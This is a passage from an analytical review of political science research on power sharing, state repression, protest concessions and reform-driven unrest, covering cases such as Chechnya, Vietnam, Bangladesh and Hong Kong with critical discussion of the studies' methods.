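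The data cover 29,734 group-years between 1946 and 2017. Groups shared power in 10,644 of them, and conflict began 221 times, or about seven times per thousand group-years. Wucherpfennig measured a group's strength by its population relative to that of the groups in government, and the credibility of the government's promises by a seven-point scale of constraints on the executive. National income and past conflict served as proxies for the cost of fighting, and the number of other excluded groups served as a proxy for the benefit to the government of a tough reputation.

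He also allowed unmeasured influences on the government's choice to correlate with those on the group's choice. For example, a hidden stock of weapons could make a government more willing to share power and a group more willing to fight. Ordinary models of strategic choice treat these influences as unrelated.

The estimates match the game's predictions fairly well. Governments rarely share power with weak groups. The probability of sharing keeps rising with a group's strength where institutions are strong, but where institutions are weak, it starts to fall once the group is about as strong as the government.

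To estimate the effect of power sharing, Wucherpfennig compared each group's predicted probability of fighting if included with its probability if excluded. On average, inclusion reduced conflict by a statistically significant amount. A conventional probit model with the same variables underestimated the reduction by almost 20%. The correction was also large among groups already sharing power and among groups that had fought before.

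These data do show selection bias, but it is much smaller than in the invented example, where it reversed the sign. This is partly because the conventional model already controls for group size, income and past conflict. If the structural model is right, the 20% is the bias those controls missed.

The model needs no instrument, but it is right only if the game is specified correctly and the unmeasured influences follow a normal distribution. Nobody can check either assumption directly. Wucherpfennig could not measure the share a group received separately from the group's strength, so he used population for both. He also reports that excluded groups had more to gain from fighting in richer countries, which is odd if income measures the cost of war.

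He acknowledges other simplifications. The game has one challenger at a time, leaves out repression, and takes institutions as given, although rulers sometimes create them to make promises believable. Nonviolent coups count as peaceful power sharing, which probably makes the policy look more effective than it is. The main result held with a different measure of credibility, with only conflicts over control of the government, and without former British and French colonies. The last check matters most because it shows that the finding does not depend on the cases behind the colonial instrument. The two approaches have different weaknesses and produce results in the same direction, though Wucherpfennig worked on both.

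### Missing wars and missing revolts

None of these methods helps if the relevant cases are missing from the data. Wucherpfennig notes that many researchers have asked why war broke out in Lebanon or Yugoslavia, and far fewer why peace held in Belgium or South Africa. In the invented example, 7.8 revolts are expected, and included groups carry out 4.2 of them. Someone who studied only the revolts would find that more than half came from groups that shared power. Power sharing prevented another 4.2 revolts, which do not appear in any dataset.

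Studies of peace settlements use an even narrower sample, because they include only wars that ended in a deal. They leave out governments that made concessions early enough to avoid war, wars that one side won, and wars that are still going on. Using an instrumental variable does not by itself correct for this selection. Cammett and Malesky (2012) used the institutions of neighbouring states as an instrument for proportional representation, but they looked only at negotiated settlements. At best, such a study can show which terms work better once the parties have agreed to settle.

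Comparing settlements with military victories widens the sample but brings back reverse causation. In an early draft of *Endogenizing Power-Sharing After Ethnonationalist Civil War*, Wucherpfennig (2011) reasons that governments concede most after a war when they expect the fighting to resume. About one in four ethnic groups that have fought an ethnic conflict fight again within ten years. If the governments that share power are those facing the groups most likely to fight again, settlements will break down more often than victories even if each settlement reduced the risk of renewed war.

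The record of repression has a similar gap, because people who expect a crackdown may never protest. In a dataset of protest events, their country looks the same as one where people did not want to protest.

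## Repression as deterrent and as provocation

In Wucherpfennig's game, an excluded group can expect p − c from fighting and nothing from staying quiet, where p is its chance of winning and c is what it loses by fighting. Repression can deter revolt by raising c or lowering p. The threat of prison or death raises c. Arresting leaders, seizing weapons or emptying the villages that feed the rebels lowers p. So do curfews, censorship and internet shutdowns, since few people will take to the streets if they can't tell whether anyone else will be there.

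Repression backfires when it makes fighting a better choice than staying quiet. Outrage has the same effect as a fall in c. Repression can also make it dangerous to stay neutral. Suppose a weak group has a p of 0.10 and a c of 0.15, so fighting is worth −0.05 and the group stays quiet. If soldiers then shell villages whether or not they harbour rebels, and the value of staying at home falls to −0.10, fighting becomes the better choice even though it is still worth −0.05.

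This happens only if rebels are safer than their neighbours. If the shells endanger both equally, each option loses 0.10 and fighting is still worse by 0.05. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, similarly argues that in real insurgencies, rebels who can't protect villagers offer them no refuge, and villagers may blame the rebels for drawing fire. In Guatemala, Kenya and Mozambique, villagers formed militias to keep insurgents out.

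Repression can also weaken a movement's moderates. In July 2024, students in Bangladesh were demanding reform of a quota system for government jobs. After police killed protesters, the movement demanded that Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina resign (Siddiqui and Roy 2025, *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution*). A student leader willing to settle for quota reform would probably have had few followers by then.

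### Whom governments repress, when and how hard

Selective repression punishes people for what they have done, while indiscriminate repression punishes them for where they live or who they are. Russia used both in Chechnya, sometimes targeting individual insurgent leaders and sometimes firing artillery at random. Siroky and Dzutsati, writing about this campaign, report that scholars and strategists generally think selective violence works better. That makes sense if people compare joining a rebellion with staying at home, because selective violence makes only joining more dangerous. But governments need to know who the rebels are to use selective violence, and they often lack that information.

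Governments can repress reactively, in response to dissent, or preventively, before it occurs. The Bangladeshi government used both within days. Police fired on marchers, and the government cut off mobile internet and imposed a curfew to stop people from gathering again.

In *The Logic of Political Violence*, Besley and Persson (2011) model preventive repression as a stage between peace and civil war. A government and an opposition each decide whether to pay for an army, and whoever ends up in power can spend public money on its own group. If there is little money to capture relative to the cost of soldiers, neither side arms. With more at stake, only the government arms, and with still more, both do. If institutions force the winner to share equally, neither side gains from fighting, so there is peace however much money is at stake.

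The data fit this model fairly well. Natural disasters made political violence more likely, and so did a Cold War-era seat on the UN Security Council, which tended to bring in aid. Both effects appeared only in countries with weak constraints on the government. About 7% of country-years since 1950 had purges of opponents but no civil war. In the model, a rise in the value of holding power could push those countries into war.

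Repression also ranges from mild to extreme, and even its mild forms differ in their effects. Siddiqui and Roy cite Ruud Koopmans's research on the German extreme right between 1990 and 1994, which found that bans and trials reduced mobilisation, while police intervention at events tended to escalate it.

Lyall describes an extreme case. In 1941, German occupation troops used tanks to raze the Russian village of Liakhovo after partisans destroyed a convoy. The number of partisan bands in the region then rose from 39 to 74. According to the historian Alexander Hill, whose work Lyall uses, existing bands had split because large groups had become too dangerous, so on his account the increase is not clear evidence of backlash. Hill concluded that German repression held down partisan violence in the region until autumn 1943, when the war was turning against Germany.

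### The threshold claim

Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, argues that government violence provokes rebels at low and moderate levels but suppresses them at extreme ones, even if most of it hits the wrong people. He assumes that civilians in a war zone mainly want to survive, so they support whichever side is less dangerous to support.

Suppose three of every four rebel bullets hit government supporters, but only one in four government bullets hits a rebel supporter. The government must then fire three times as many bullets to inflict equal losses, or 300 if the rebels can fire at most 100. Below 300, more government violence leads the rebels to use more as well. Above it, the rebels can no longer match the government's violence or replace their losses, and civilians abandon them. At 300 bullets, though, 225 miss their intended targets, and many of those may hit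 people who support neither side.

Zhukov tested this in Chechnya with reports from Memorial, a Russian human rights organisation, that cover 35,130 acts of government violence, ranging from arrests to air strikes, and 9,451 rebel attacks. He grouped them by district and month from 2000 to 2012, which gave 2,016 observations, and estimated the number of rebel attacks one month after each level of government violence. To reduce selection bias, he gave less weight to cases where the level of government violence was typical for local conditions.

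He fitted the data in two ways. With a smooth curve, he estimated that an average district would have fewer than one rebel attack after a month without government violence, 18 after a month with 100 government operations, and fewer than one after a month with 250. With a model that allows a sudden break, attacks rose to 26 after 100 operations and kept rising to 297 at 187 operations a month, where they dropped to under 20.

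The figure of 297 can't be taken literally, because no district ever had more than 64 rebel attacks in a month. The model extended a steep upward line into a range with little data, which exaggerates the fall. The smooth curve fits the district data slightly better, but it is symmetrical on the logarithmic scale Zhukov used, so how it falls at high levels of violence depends partly on its shape at low levels, where most of the observations are. Fighting also tends to subside after its worst months whatever the government does, and weighting corrects for this only as far as the measured conditions capture it.

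Zhukov then looked for the same pattern in 71 countries, using four datasets of violent events: ACLED, UCDP's georeferenced data, the Political Instability Task Force's (PITF) atrocities data, and the Social Conflict Analysis Database (SCAD). Here each observation covered one province in one month, and opposition activity included riots and protests as well as armed attacks.

| Dataset | Countries | Opposition violence rises, then falls (smooth curve) | Rises, then falls (sudden break) | Only rises (smooth curve) |
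|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 52 | 94% | 96% | 4% |
| UCDP | 33 | 85% | 94% | 12% |
| PITF | 24 | 60% | 65% | 5% |
| SCAD | 35 | 71% | 80% | 9% |

The pattern is common, but a country can count towards the 94% without its government having suppressed a rebellion, because a few exceptionally violent months in a few provinces can bend its curve downwards. In the PITF data, Zhukov also included countries with as few as three different levels of government violence, which is very little information for drawing a curve. The ACLED and UCDP results are more persuasive because he required at least ten levels.

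Governments rarely reach the threshold. In Chechnya, the average district had 17 government operations a month, about an eleventh of the threshold of 187. Across countries, the typical threshold in the smooth curves was 11.5 standard deviations above a country's average monthly repression, or 5.7 where the government had many secret police agencies. In the models with a break, it was much lower, at 3.9 and 1.3 respectively. A threshold may well exist in many wars, but these estimates differ too much to locate it with any confidence.

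The study also begins after fighting has started. It concerns how governments suppress rebellions, and says much less about whether repression prevents them.

### Shelling in Chechnya and bombing in Vietnam

Two studies with stronger designs reached opposite conclusions about indiscriminate violence. Lyall studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on or near Chechen villages and towns between 2000 and 2005. About 71% came from a base at Shali, where Russian doctrine called for "harassment and interdiction" fire, meaning barrages at random times without evidence of enemy movement. The rest came from Khankala, and Lyall attributes them mainly to drunk soldiers and accidents. Neither cause depended much on how rebellious a village was.

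Lyall also matched each shelled village to a similar one that artillery had not hit, using population, poverty, altitude and other characteristics, along with rebel attacks and Russian sweeps in the previous 90 days. He then compared how attacks changed over the next 90 days. The average number of attacks fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others, a relative drop of 0.51 attacks, or 24%. Over all the strikes, that comes to about 81 fewer attacks (95% confidence interval 28 to 136).

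Lyall found no sign that the rebels had simply moved to neighbouring villages, since attacks did not differ significantly between the neighbours of shelled villages and the neighbours of villages that were not shelled. He also found no sign that revenge built up slowly over the 90 days, since a first attack was most likely in the two weeks after a strike.

Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, studied American bombing in South Vietnam. From 1969, American advisers answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy. A computer turned the answers into partial scores from 1 to 5, rounded each to a whole number, and combined them into a single security rating. A partial score of 4.49 became 4 and one of 4.50 became 5, so two nearly identical hamlets could receive different ratings. Planners used the ratings when allocating air strikes,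 and hamlets just below a cutoff were bombed more than those just above it.

This regression discontinuity design uses a hamlet's side of the cutoff as an instrument for bombing. It requires that the rating affected hamlets only through air strikes. Dell and Querubin found no evidence that commanders used the rating to allocate ground troops. In a 1969 pilot, when the computer produced ratings but nobody sent them to planners, hamlets on either side of the cutoffs did not diverge.

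They estimate that going from no bombing to the average amount made a village 27 percentage points more likely to have a Viet Cong guerrilla squad (the sample average was 38%). The same increase made the Viet Cong's political organisation 25 points more likely to be active, a Viet Cong attack 9 points more likely, and tax collection by the local government 25 points less likely. Since the squads consisted of local part-time fighters, insurgents moving between villages can't fully explain these results.

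### Why the two studies disagree

Zhukov's threshold doesn't explain the disagreement well. It could if Russia had exceeded the threshold and the United States had not, but most of Chechnya was far below the level he estimated. By his account, extra violence there should usually have provoked more attacks, yet Lyall found fewer. The two studies measure different things, since Zhukov counted all government violence in a district and Lyall isolated a single strike on a village, but their findings are still hard to reconcile.

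The length of time probably matters more. Lyall measured attacks for 90 days after a strike and warned against drawing conclusions about the outcome of the war. Dell and Querubin measured bombing and its effects over several quarters, up to the American withdrawal. In Vietnam, bombing worsened a hamlet's security, which lowered its next rating and made further bombing more likely. Rebels might lie low after a single strike but gain recruits during a long campaign.

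The rebels also differed. By 2005, Chechnya had an estimated 500 to 750 active fighters, down from at least 10,000 at the start of the war. The Viet Cong had North Vietnam's backing and roots in the struggle against French rule. Lyall expects weak groups that depend on local people to be the most likely to stop attacking when villagers ask. The Viet Cong were better able to keep attacking, and many Vietnamese saw the Americans as successors to the French.

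The studies also estimate effects for different places. Dell and Querubin's results apply to hamlets that planners bombed because a rating fell just below a cutoff. A hamlet with a known Viet Cong headquarters would have been a target whatever its rating, and bombing it might have been more effective. Lyall's results apply to Chechen villages within artillery range, including many that Russian soldiers had already swept. More shelling may add little outrage where people already hate the army.

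Neither study shows that indiscriminate violence is the best way to reduce attacks. Lyall notes that Russia never tried to win over the Chechen population, so he had no milder strategy to compare with shelling. Dell and Querubin could compare strategies at the boundary between two military regions. The US Army commanded one side and relied on firepower. The Marines commanded the other, where they put small units in villages and provided more local aid. Hamlets just inside the Marine region suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks than those just across the boundary. Other differences between the two services may have contributed, but the result does not support the view that more firepower would have worked better.

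### Why the threshold is no recommendation

American commanders in Vietnam called their version of the threshold the crossover point, at which Viet Cong deaths and defections would exceed new recruits. The United States dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every inhabitant of South Vietnam without reaching a lasting crossover. When the bombing didn't end the war, military leaders argued that they had not bombed enough.

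Zhukov's theory can be defended against contrary evidence in the same way. Whenever repression fails, one can say that the government stopped short of the threshold. Only cases beyond the threshold can really test the claim, and he has the least data on those cases.

A government also can't know in advance how much violence the rebels can withstand, and it does worst if it escalates only part of the way. Zhukov estimates that in Chechnya, 100 operations a month led to between 18 and 26 rebel attacks, while no operations led to fewer than one attack. A government that escalates and then runs out of soldiers, money or willingness to kill may face a larger rebellion than it began with.

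Even when repression works, governments have to keep it up. Zhukov points out that violence returned to Chechnya in the 1990s after two centuries of Russian and Soviet efforts to suppress it, including mass deportation. Informers, surveillance, censorship and travel restrictions let governments deter revolt with less killing, but people then live in a police state. After civil wars, over 75% of regimes that created new secret police agencies were still in place 50 years later, compared with 47% of those that did not.

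These estimates also measure rebel attacks, a much narrower outcome than peace. A district with 250 government operations and almost no rebel attacks counts as a success for repression, though its residents might have been safer with fewer soldiers, even if a few rebels remained. Zhukov says that his purpose is not to advise dictators, and Lyall describes random violence against civilians as morally abhorrent and a war crime.

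Suppressing attacks can also leave behind attitudes that make another war possible. Barceló (2025), in *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence*, reanalysed data from 172 studies in more than 50 countries. People exposed to wartime violence were more hostile to their former enemies, felt more threatened by them and identified more strongly with their own side. Most of these effects held up in studies with stronger causal designs, and they did not depend much on how long ago the war had been. In an earlier review of 16 papers, victims of violence had seemed more cooperative. With far more data, Barceló found that they joined more social groups but were no more trusting or altruistic. These findings concern attitudes rather than revolts, but they suggest that 90 days is too short to judge the harm done by shelling a village.

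### Rebels who want a share of the spoils

Repression may also affect people who rebel for money differently from people who rebel for a cause. Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr (2022), in *Rebel Motivations and Repression*, model a revolt that each person in a population decides whether to join. Joining has a downside, which repression makes worse. The revolt succeeds if the share of people who join exceeds the strength of the regime, which nobody knows exactly.

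Rebels who want justice or a place in history each receive a reward of 1 if they win, however many others took part. Rebels who want oil revenue or government jobs divide a fixed prize, so each gets 1 if everyone joins and 2 if half join.

Suppose 80 of 100 people would join a rebellion and have a 60% chance of winning. An idealist can expect 0.60 from joining, and a person seeking spoils can expect 0.75 (60% of a hundred-unit prize split 80 ways). Repression then keeps 30 people at home and lowers the chance of winning to 45%. The idealist's expected reward falls to 0.45, but the spoils-seeker's rises to 0.90 because the prize is now split 50 ways. These numbers are invented, and in the full model participation adjusts until nobody wants to change their decision, but they illustrate why people seeking spoils are harder to deter. The argument doesn't require the government to kill anyone,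 since shares grow when people stay at home.

A government therefore gains more by repressing idealists and will repress them more. But Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr add that repression often leaves behind a committed core of activists, and a core of idealists is better at starting a new movement later because newcomers don't reduce anyone's reward. Idealists are thus easier to deter at first but more likely to turn an early defeat into a later victory.

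This may partly explain why studies of repression disagree. If governments mostly repress idealists, and idealistic movements are weaker to begin with, a researcher who ignores motives will attribute some of that weakness to repression. In that case, repression will also be most common where it works best.

The argument depends on idealists caring about victory. Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr defend this assumption with Elisabeth Wood's research on El Salvador, where insurgents took pride in successful action and considered their chances. The assumption fits less well for someone who wants revenge whether or not the revolt succeeds. The model also leaves out outrage. In the model, repression makes joining more dangerous but never increases the desire to join. The model can therefore explain why repression deters some rebels less than others, but not why bombing strengthened the Viet Cong.

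### Visible and hidden repression

The outrage that repression provokes depends on what people see. On 16 July 2024, police in Bangladesh killed six protesters, including Abu Sayeed, a 23-year-old student who stood unarmed with his arms outstretched. A video of his death circulated almost immediately. Protests that had been concentrated around Dhaka spread across the country, despite hundreds of deaths and a curfew with orders to shoot on sight, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled on 5 August.

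Siddiqui and Roy compared daily deaths and protests across Bangladesh's eight administrative divisions from June 2024 until Sheikh Hasina's fall. They controlled for fixed differences between divisions and for anything that affected the whole country on a given day. Local deaths had no statistically significant effect on the next day's protests before 16 July, but led to significantly more protests from that day on.

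They interpret this as a moral shock that changed how people responded to repression. That is plausible, but the first wave of killings came on 16 July, so there was little lethal repression before then from which to estimate an effect. The outcome is also protest and rioting rather than armed rebellion. Still, the case gives a reason to doubt that the amount of violence alone determines the response, as it does in Zhukov's theory, because one filmed killing may provoke more people than many unseen ones.

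Governments seem to understand this. Under Brazil's military dictatorship, torturers had instructions to "press hard without leaving marks", as Titova, Canen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Revealed and Concealed Repression*. In their model, a regime that can hide repression more easily uses more of it but reveals less, so it can look more tolerant as it becomes more brutal. In records from Brazil's truth commission, hidden repression tended to be lower when visible repression was higher, which fits the model.

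Any study that counts reported events can miss repression that governments conceal. If governments hide the acts most likely to cause outrage, the repression that researchers can see will provoke less backlash than the hidden acts would if everyone knew about them. Estimates of deterrence could also be wrong, because a movement that seems to have collapsed after a few arrests may also have suffered many disappearances.

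Titova and colleagues tried to estimate hidden repression in Russia from 2020 to 2025 by combining records of visible repression with surveys of what Russians thought of activists. Visible repression rose, but their estimate of total repression was close to its maximum throughout. Repression of activists whom the public thought beneficial fell, which suggests that more Russians came to see the state's actions as legitimate. If the estimates are roughly right, the state became more willing to repress openly as the public became less likely to object, but they depend on the model and on how honestly people answer surveys in an authoritarian country.

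## Whether concessions satisfy challengers or invite more demands

A government that makes concessions to protesters wants them to go home, but may worry that they will return with new demands. Either outcome is easy to explain afterwards, so it helps to consider what would have to be true for each to happen.

### Why a concession might end a protest

Protesting takes time and may get people arrested, so once protesters have what they wanted, they have no reason to continue. Leuschner and Hellmeier cite a formal model by Pierskalla in which the opposition always stops after the government accommodates it, provided that it finds the concession credible. The argument therefore holds only if protesters' demands stay fixed, the government's offer meets them, and people trust the government to keep its promise.

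De Vogel and Sun argue in *Concessions and Protest Demobilization* that a concession that satisfies only some protesters may still end the protest by dividing them. In their model, moderates value a promise of reform as a symbol, while radicals value only reforms that the government carries out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60,000 moderates and 40,000 radicals are in the streets, and the government will keep a promise only if it still faces at least 80,000 people. If half the moderates go home when they hear the promise, 70,000 people remain. That is too few to force the government to deliver, so the radicals have little reason to stay, and the government can break its word.

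Concessions become less effective as moderates learn not to trust the government. One example is Morocco's February 20 Movement, which organised mass protests in 2011 and 2012. In *Killing contention*, Badran drew on interviews with the movement and concluded that reforms and limited repression together divided and weakened it, so reforms alone don't explain its decline.

Some governments only need to break a protest's momentum. *Buying Time*, which covers subsidy reforms in Jordan and Egypt, describes "temporary concessions", in which a government reverses an unpopular policy, waits for the protests to subside and then brings the policy back.

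Concessions may also make people less angry. In a survey experiment in Argentina, *The forgotten protest dynamics* (2026) found that both partial and full accommodation reduced anger, which made people less willing to protest. Ignoring protesters also reduced people's willingness to protest, by lowering both hope and anger. But survey answers are weaker evidence than actual behavior, and Argentines can vote out a government that breaks its promises.

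### Why a concession might prolong a protest

When people don't know how strong their government is, a concession can help them judge. Suppose they think a weak government and a strong one are equally likely, and that weak governments concede to 60% of protests and strong ones to 20%. After a concession, the probability that the government is weak rises from 50% to 75%. If weak and strong governments conceded equally often, people would learn nothing. *Concessions and Information Cascades in Autocracies* (Kishishita, Takagi and Tung, 2019) models reform using this kind of learning. In an information cascade, people treat what others do as evidence, so if a few people protest because they conclude that the regime is weak, many more may join them.

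People may also learn which methods work. Klein and Regan's *Dynamics of political protests* examined protests from 1990 to 2014 and found that governments tended to accommodate protests that caused a lot of disruption, and to use coercion when meeting the demands would have meant giving up a lot. Protesters who notice this have a reason to cause more disruption next time, even against a strong government.

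Demands can also grow. In a country that represses independent organisations, people hide their opinions and discover how many others share them only when a large protest breaks out. At rallies they meet, exchange ideas and add new demands. If the movement has no recognised leaders, nobody can accept a government offer on everyone's behalf.

Finally, protesters may not believe the promise. Leuschner and Hellmeier point out that restarting a protest is usually harder than continuing one, so people who expect the government to break its promise will stay in the streets while they are still strong.

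Each of these problems needs a different remedy. A law that is hard to repeal might reassure people who distrust the government, but it would not make the government look stronger. The government should concede early if the problem is growing demands, but conceding at the first sign of protest could be a mistake if the problem is that it looks weak.

### Protests in 18 autocracies

Leuschner and Hellmeier group 2,587 protest events from 1991 to 2012 into 1,194 episodes. An episode continued as long as another protest followed in the same map square within seven days.

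They estimate 40% more protests in the following week for each additional concession, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 53%. The estimate controls for turnout, violence, the protesters' demands, and fixed differences between places and between years. It barely changed when they added controls for national income, the risk of a coup, and protests elsewhere in the country.

The 40% increase is small in absolute terms. The 1,194 episodes contain only 1,495 weeks of protest, so most lasted no longer than a week. In the simplest version of the model, about 0.27 protests followed a week without concessions, so a 40% increase means roughly 0.1 extra protests, or one for every nine or ten concessions. Some episodes were much longer, such as 38 days in Egypt in 2011 and 43 days in Syria in 2012, where protests continued without any concession.

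It is also uncertain whether concessions cause further protest, because governments may concede to the protests they expect to last. In a separate dataset, protests that won a concession lasted almost seven days on average and the others lasted two, but a longer protest also has more time to win one. The weekly analysis reduces this problem because it measures only what happens after the concession. But it controls for the number of protests in the previous week, not in the week of the concession. A week with ten protests gives the government ten chances to concede, and more protests will probably follow anyway. Leuschner and Hellmeier got similar results when they used the share of a week's protests that received a concession, which removes much of this problem.

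The study also used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in protest after an episode's first concession with the change elsewhere over the same period. Without controls for the character of the protests, the first concession added about one protest a week. With those controls, it added 0.38 protests a week (standard error 0.21), which is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The 95% confidence interval, about −0.03 to 0.79, includes zero.

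Leuschner and Hellmeier are somewhat reassured that this coefficient is close to the 0.334 in their main model. That seems to be a mistake, because the 0.38 is a number of protests, while the 0.334 is the logarithm of a ratio. Both estimates are positive, but measured in protests, the second is more than three times as large as the first.

The result may also be weak evidence about real concessions. Neutral replies were the most common kind of concession in the data, and they could easily prolong a protest that a substantial offer would have ended. Leuschner and Hellmeier tested each type of concession separately, but the stronger ones were too rare for precise estimates. Most concessions came from interim regimes, which people may already have seen as weak, although the effect did not differ detectably between regime types.

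The data cover selected campaigns, so they leave out any concession that satisfied people before a campaign formed. They also use the number of protests as the outcome, and that number could rise while turnout falls. Leuschner and Hellmeier's finding and de Vogel and Sun's theory could both be right if moderates stop protesting and radicals protest more often.

None of this evidence measures rebellion. Twenty more marches may bring a country closer to civil war, or they may take the place of armed conflict.

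### Hong Kong in 2019

Several of these explanations apply at once to Hong Kong, which Leuschner and Hellmeier use to illustrate their argument. The protests of 2019 began with one demand, that the government withdraw a bill allowing extradition to mainland China. Over the following weeks, protesters added four more, including an investigation into police violence and popular elections. The government postponed the bill and later, as the demonstrations continued, withdrew it, but the protests went on after the withdrawal.

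When the Hong Kong government withdrew the extradition bill in 2019, it fully met the protesters' original demand, but they had already added four more. The withdrawal therefore did not create the new demands, and it might have been enough if it had come in the first week.

The postponement fits rather better with the idea that concessions embolden people. Protesters received half of what they had asked for, kept up the pressure and received the other half, so anyone watching would have concluded that pressure worked.

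Many activists also feared that the authorities would pass the bill later. A security law introduced in 2020 seems to confirm that fear, since it allowed extradition to the mainland, but it followed continued protests and so doesn't show what the government would have done if the protests had ended when it withdrew the bill.

The government also had nobody to negotiate with, because activists had organised without leaders after the crackdown that followed the Umbrella Movement of 2014. This presumably made the movement harder to suppress, but it also meant nobody could promise to end the protests in return for a better offer. A government that jails protest leaders may therefore find it harder to make a deal with the next movement.

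### Concessions that worked, and some that did not

Leuschner and Hellmeier cite earlier studies with results that go against their own. Inclán studied protests from 1994 to 2003 by the Zapatistas, an indigenous movement in southern Mexico, and found no increase after procedural concessions. Hummel found that in Kyrgyzstan, even concessions unrelated to the original complaint kept protest from spreading.

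Hummel's result fits neither view well. An unrelated benefit should not have stopped people who protested only to win particular demands, and it should have led to more protest if every concession made a government look weak. Perhaps an unrelated benefit improves people's lives without showing them that a particular demand succeeded. That would make it useful to a government worried about encouraging other protesters, though one country is limited evidence.

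The effect can also depend on who might revolt. Woo and Conrad found that when autocrats create democratic institutions, the risk of mass mobilisation rises but the risk of a coup by the elite falls. A ruler who fears his generals more than crowds could reasonably accept that trade-off, though his decision would look like a mistake to anyone counting only protests.

Cunningham's research on separatists found that internally divided movements are more likely to receive concessions, and her other work suggests that they also react more violently to them. This is a problem for governments that make concessions to divide a movement. A faction that accepts an offer may leave the others angrier or competing for its supporters, and even a few hundred holdouts, too few for a mass protest, can fight a guerrilla war. Concessions and repression can also interfere with each other. Rasler found that a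 mix of the two increased opposition in Iran before the 1979 revolution.

### Reforms that a weak state cannot carry out

Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer, thought that a bad government was usually in most danger when it began to reform. In *The Tocqueville Paradox*, Finkel and Gehlbach (2018) offer the explanation that a ruler who promises a reform has to rely on local elites to carry out much of it, and those elites often stand to lose from it. This explanation doesn't require the ruler to be dishonest or look weak.

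Their model concerns the transfer of a resource such as land. The ruler promises people a share γ of it. Local elites control a fraction λ of the resource and decide what share x of that fraction to hand over. The state transfers the promised share of the rest by itself. People compare what they get both with what they had before, γ₀, and with what the ruler promised. The weight they put on the improvement is β, and the weight they put on the shortfall is 1 − β. After simplification, their grievance is

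λ(γ − x) − β(γ − γ₀).

Challengers revolt if their grievance exceeds the cost of revolting, which is partly random. Elites lose some of their land in a revolt, so they give up enough land to reduce the risk, but only as much as serves their own interests.

The invented example below applies the model to peasants who have no land at the start and a β of 0.2. Landlords would lose 52.5% of their land in a revolt. The peasants' cost of revolting is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.22 and 0.62. If it is negative, they would find revolt worthwhile even without a grievance.

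| Land under landlords' control (λ) | Share promised (γ) | Share of all land that peasants receive | Grievance | Risk of revolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 20% | 0.28 | 60% |
| 80% | 100% | 40% | 0.40 | 74% |
| 10% | 60% | 54% | −0.06 | 19% |
| 10% | 100% | 90% | −0.10 | 14% |

When landlords control most of the land, the more generous promise makes revolt more likely, even though it more than doubles what peasants receive. The landlords raise the share they hand over from 10% to 25%, but the promise rises by 40 percentage points, so the gap between promise and delivery widens from 50 points to 75. When the state controls most of the land, the more generous promise makes revolt less likely. In general, a bigger reform raises the risk of revolt when λ is greater than β and lowers it when λ is less than β.

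A ruler could avoid the problem by punishing elites who don't carry out the whole reform. If the penalty is large enough, they comply, and a more ambitious reform is then safer. But a state with too few officials to transfer land will often have too few to check on landlords.

Unlike in a commitment problem, the ruler in this case may sincerely intend to keep the promise. A guarantor who checked only whether the ruler was acting in bad faith would miss the problem, and the country might need land surveyors more than peacekeepers.

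After Russia emancipated its serfs in 1861, unrest rose among former serfs but not among peasants on state land, whom the reform did not directly affect. The unrest came while the reform was being implemented, so a study covering only the week after the announcement would have missed it.

Finkel and Gehlbach describe other cases in *Reform and Rebellion in Weak States*. Land reform in Peru encouraged unrest under President Fernando Belaúnde, but not among the peasants who gained land under his successor, Juan Velasco. Tiberius Gracchus's land reform in ancient Rome seems not to have provoked the citizens it was meant to help, but it may have contributed to a war with Rome's Italian allies. Bolivia carried out its land reform through a central commission dominated by supporters of the reform, and the peasants who gained land did not rebel.

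These cases fit the theory, but they differ in many ways besides who carried out the reform. Velasco led a military government, for instance, and peasants may have thought it more dangerous to defy. The theory also depends on β, which is hard to measure. If people cared mainly about whether their lives had improved, with β above 0.8 in the example, even a reform that landlords controlled would become safer as it grew. And if people revolt partly to seize the land, the effect has the same direction but gets smaller as that motive becomes more important. Even so, it seems unwise for a government to promise all of the land if it can deliver only 40%.

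### Whether a concession to one group encourages others

A concession that satisfies one group could still lead another to rebel. Suppose it costs a government 5 to meet a separatist group's demand and 20 to fight the group. If this were the only group, the government should concede. But if four more groups would then make the same demand, conceding to all five costs 25, and fighting the first is cheaper as long as the fight deters the rest. If it deters only two of the four, fighting the first and conceding to the remaining two costs 30, which is more than conceding to all five.

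The domino argument, that conceding to one group encourages others to challenge the government, holds only if the other groups want something similar, learn from the first case, and are about as able to rebel as the first group. It also requires that fighting the first group reliably deters the others, and the evidence on repression gives little reason to expect that.

Walter has argued that governments fight early separatists to build a reputation that discourages later ones, which is the idea behind the reputation term in Wucherpfennig's game. She found that governments were less willing to accommodate a separatist group when the country contained more groups that might follow it. This shows that governments fear further demands, but not that the fear is justified. Erika Forsberg looked for domino effects after territorial concessions to separatists and found no evidence of them.

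The two findings are compatible. If governments refuse to concede wherever they expect imitators, the concessions that researchers can observe will mostly come from places with few potential imitators. Finding no further revolts in those places would not show that a government facing many restless regions could concede safely. It does count against the stronger claim, which leaders have often used to justify refusing concessions, that any territorial concession starts a chain of revolts.

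Other groups may pay more attention to how a concession was won than to whether the government made it. In *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, Thomas used monthly data on African civil wars from 1989 to 2010 to study terrorism, meaning violence against non-military targets for political ends. Rebel groups that carried out more terrorist attacks were more likely to take part in negotiations and received more concessions.

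Earlier studies mostly concluded that terrorism fails. Thomas argues that they judged it only by policy concessions and mostly studied groups that relied almost entirely on terrorism. Rebels often want talks for their own sake, because talks give them recognition. Of the 106 groups in the African data, 36 explicitly demanded negotiations. Talks also lead to other gains, since 64% of concessions came in months when negotiations took place.

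In Thomas's account, attacks work by showing civilians that the government can't protect them, so some turn to the rebels for safety. The government may also retaliate indiscriminately, which drives more people away. As it loses support and territory, the government becomes more willing to negotiate. If that is right, the concessions reflect real losses, and a government that refused to make them might lose more.

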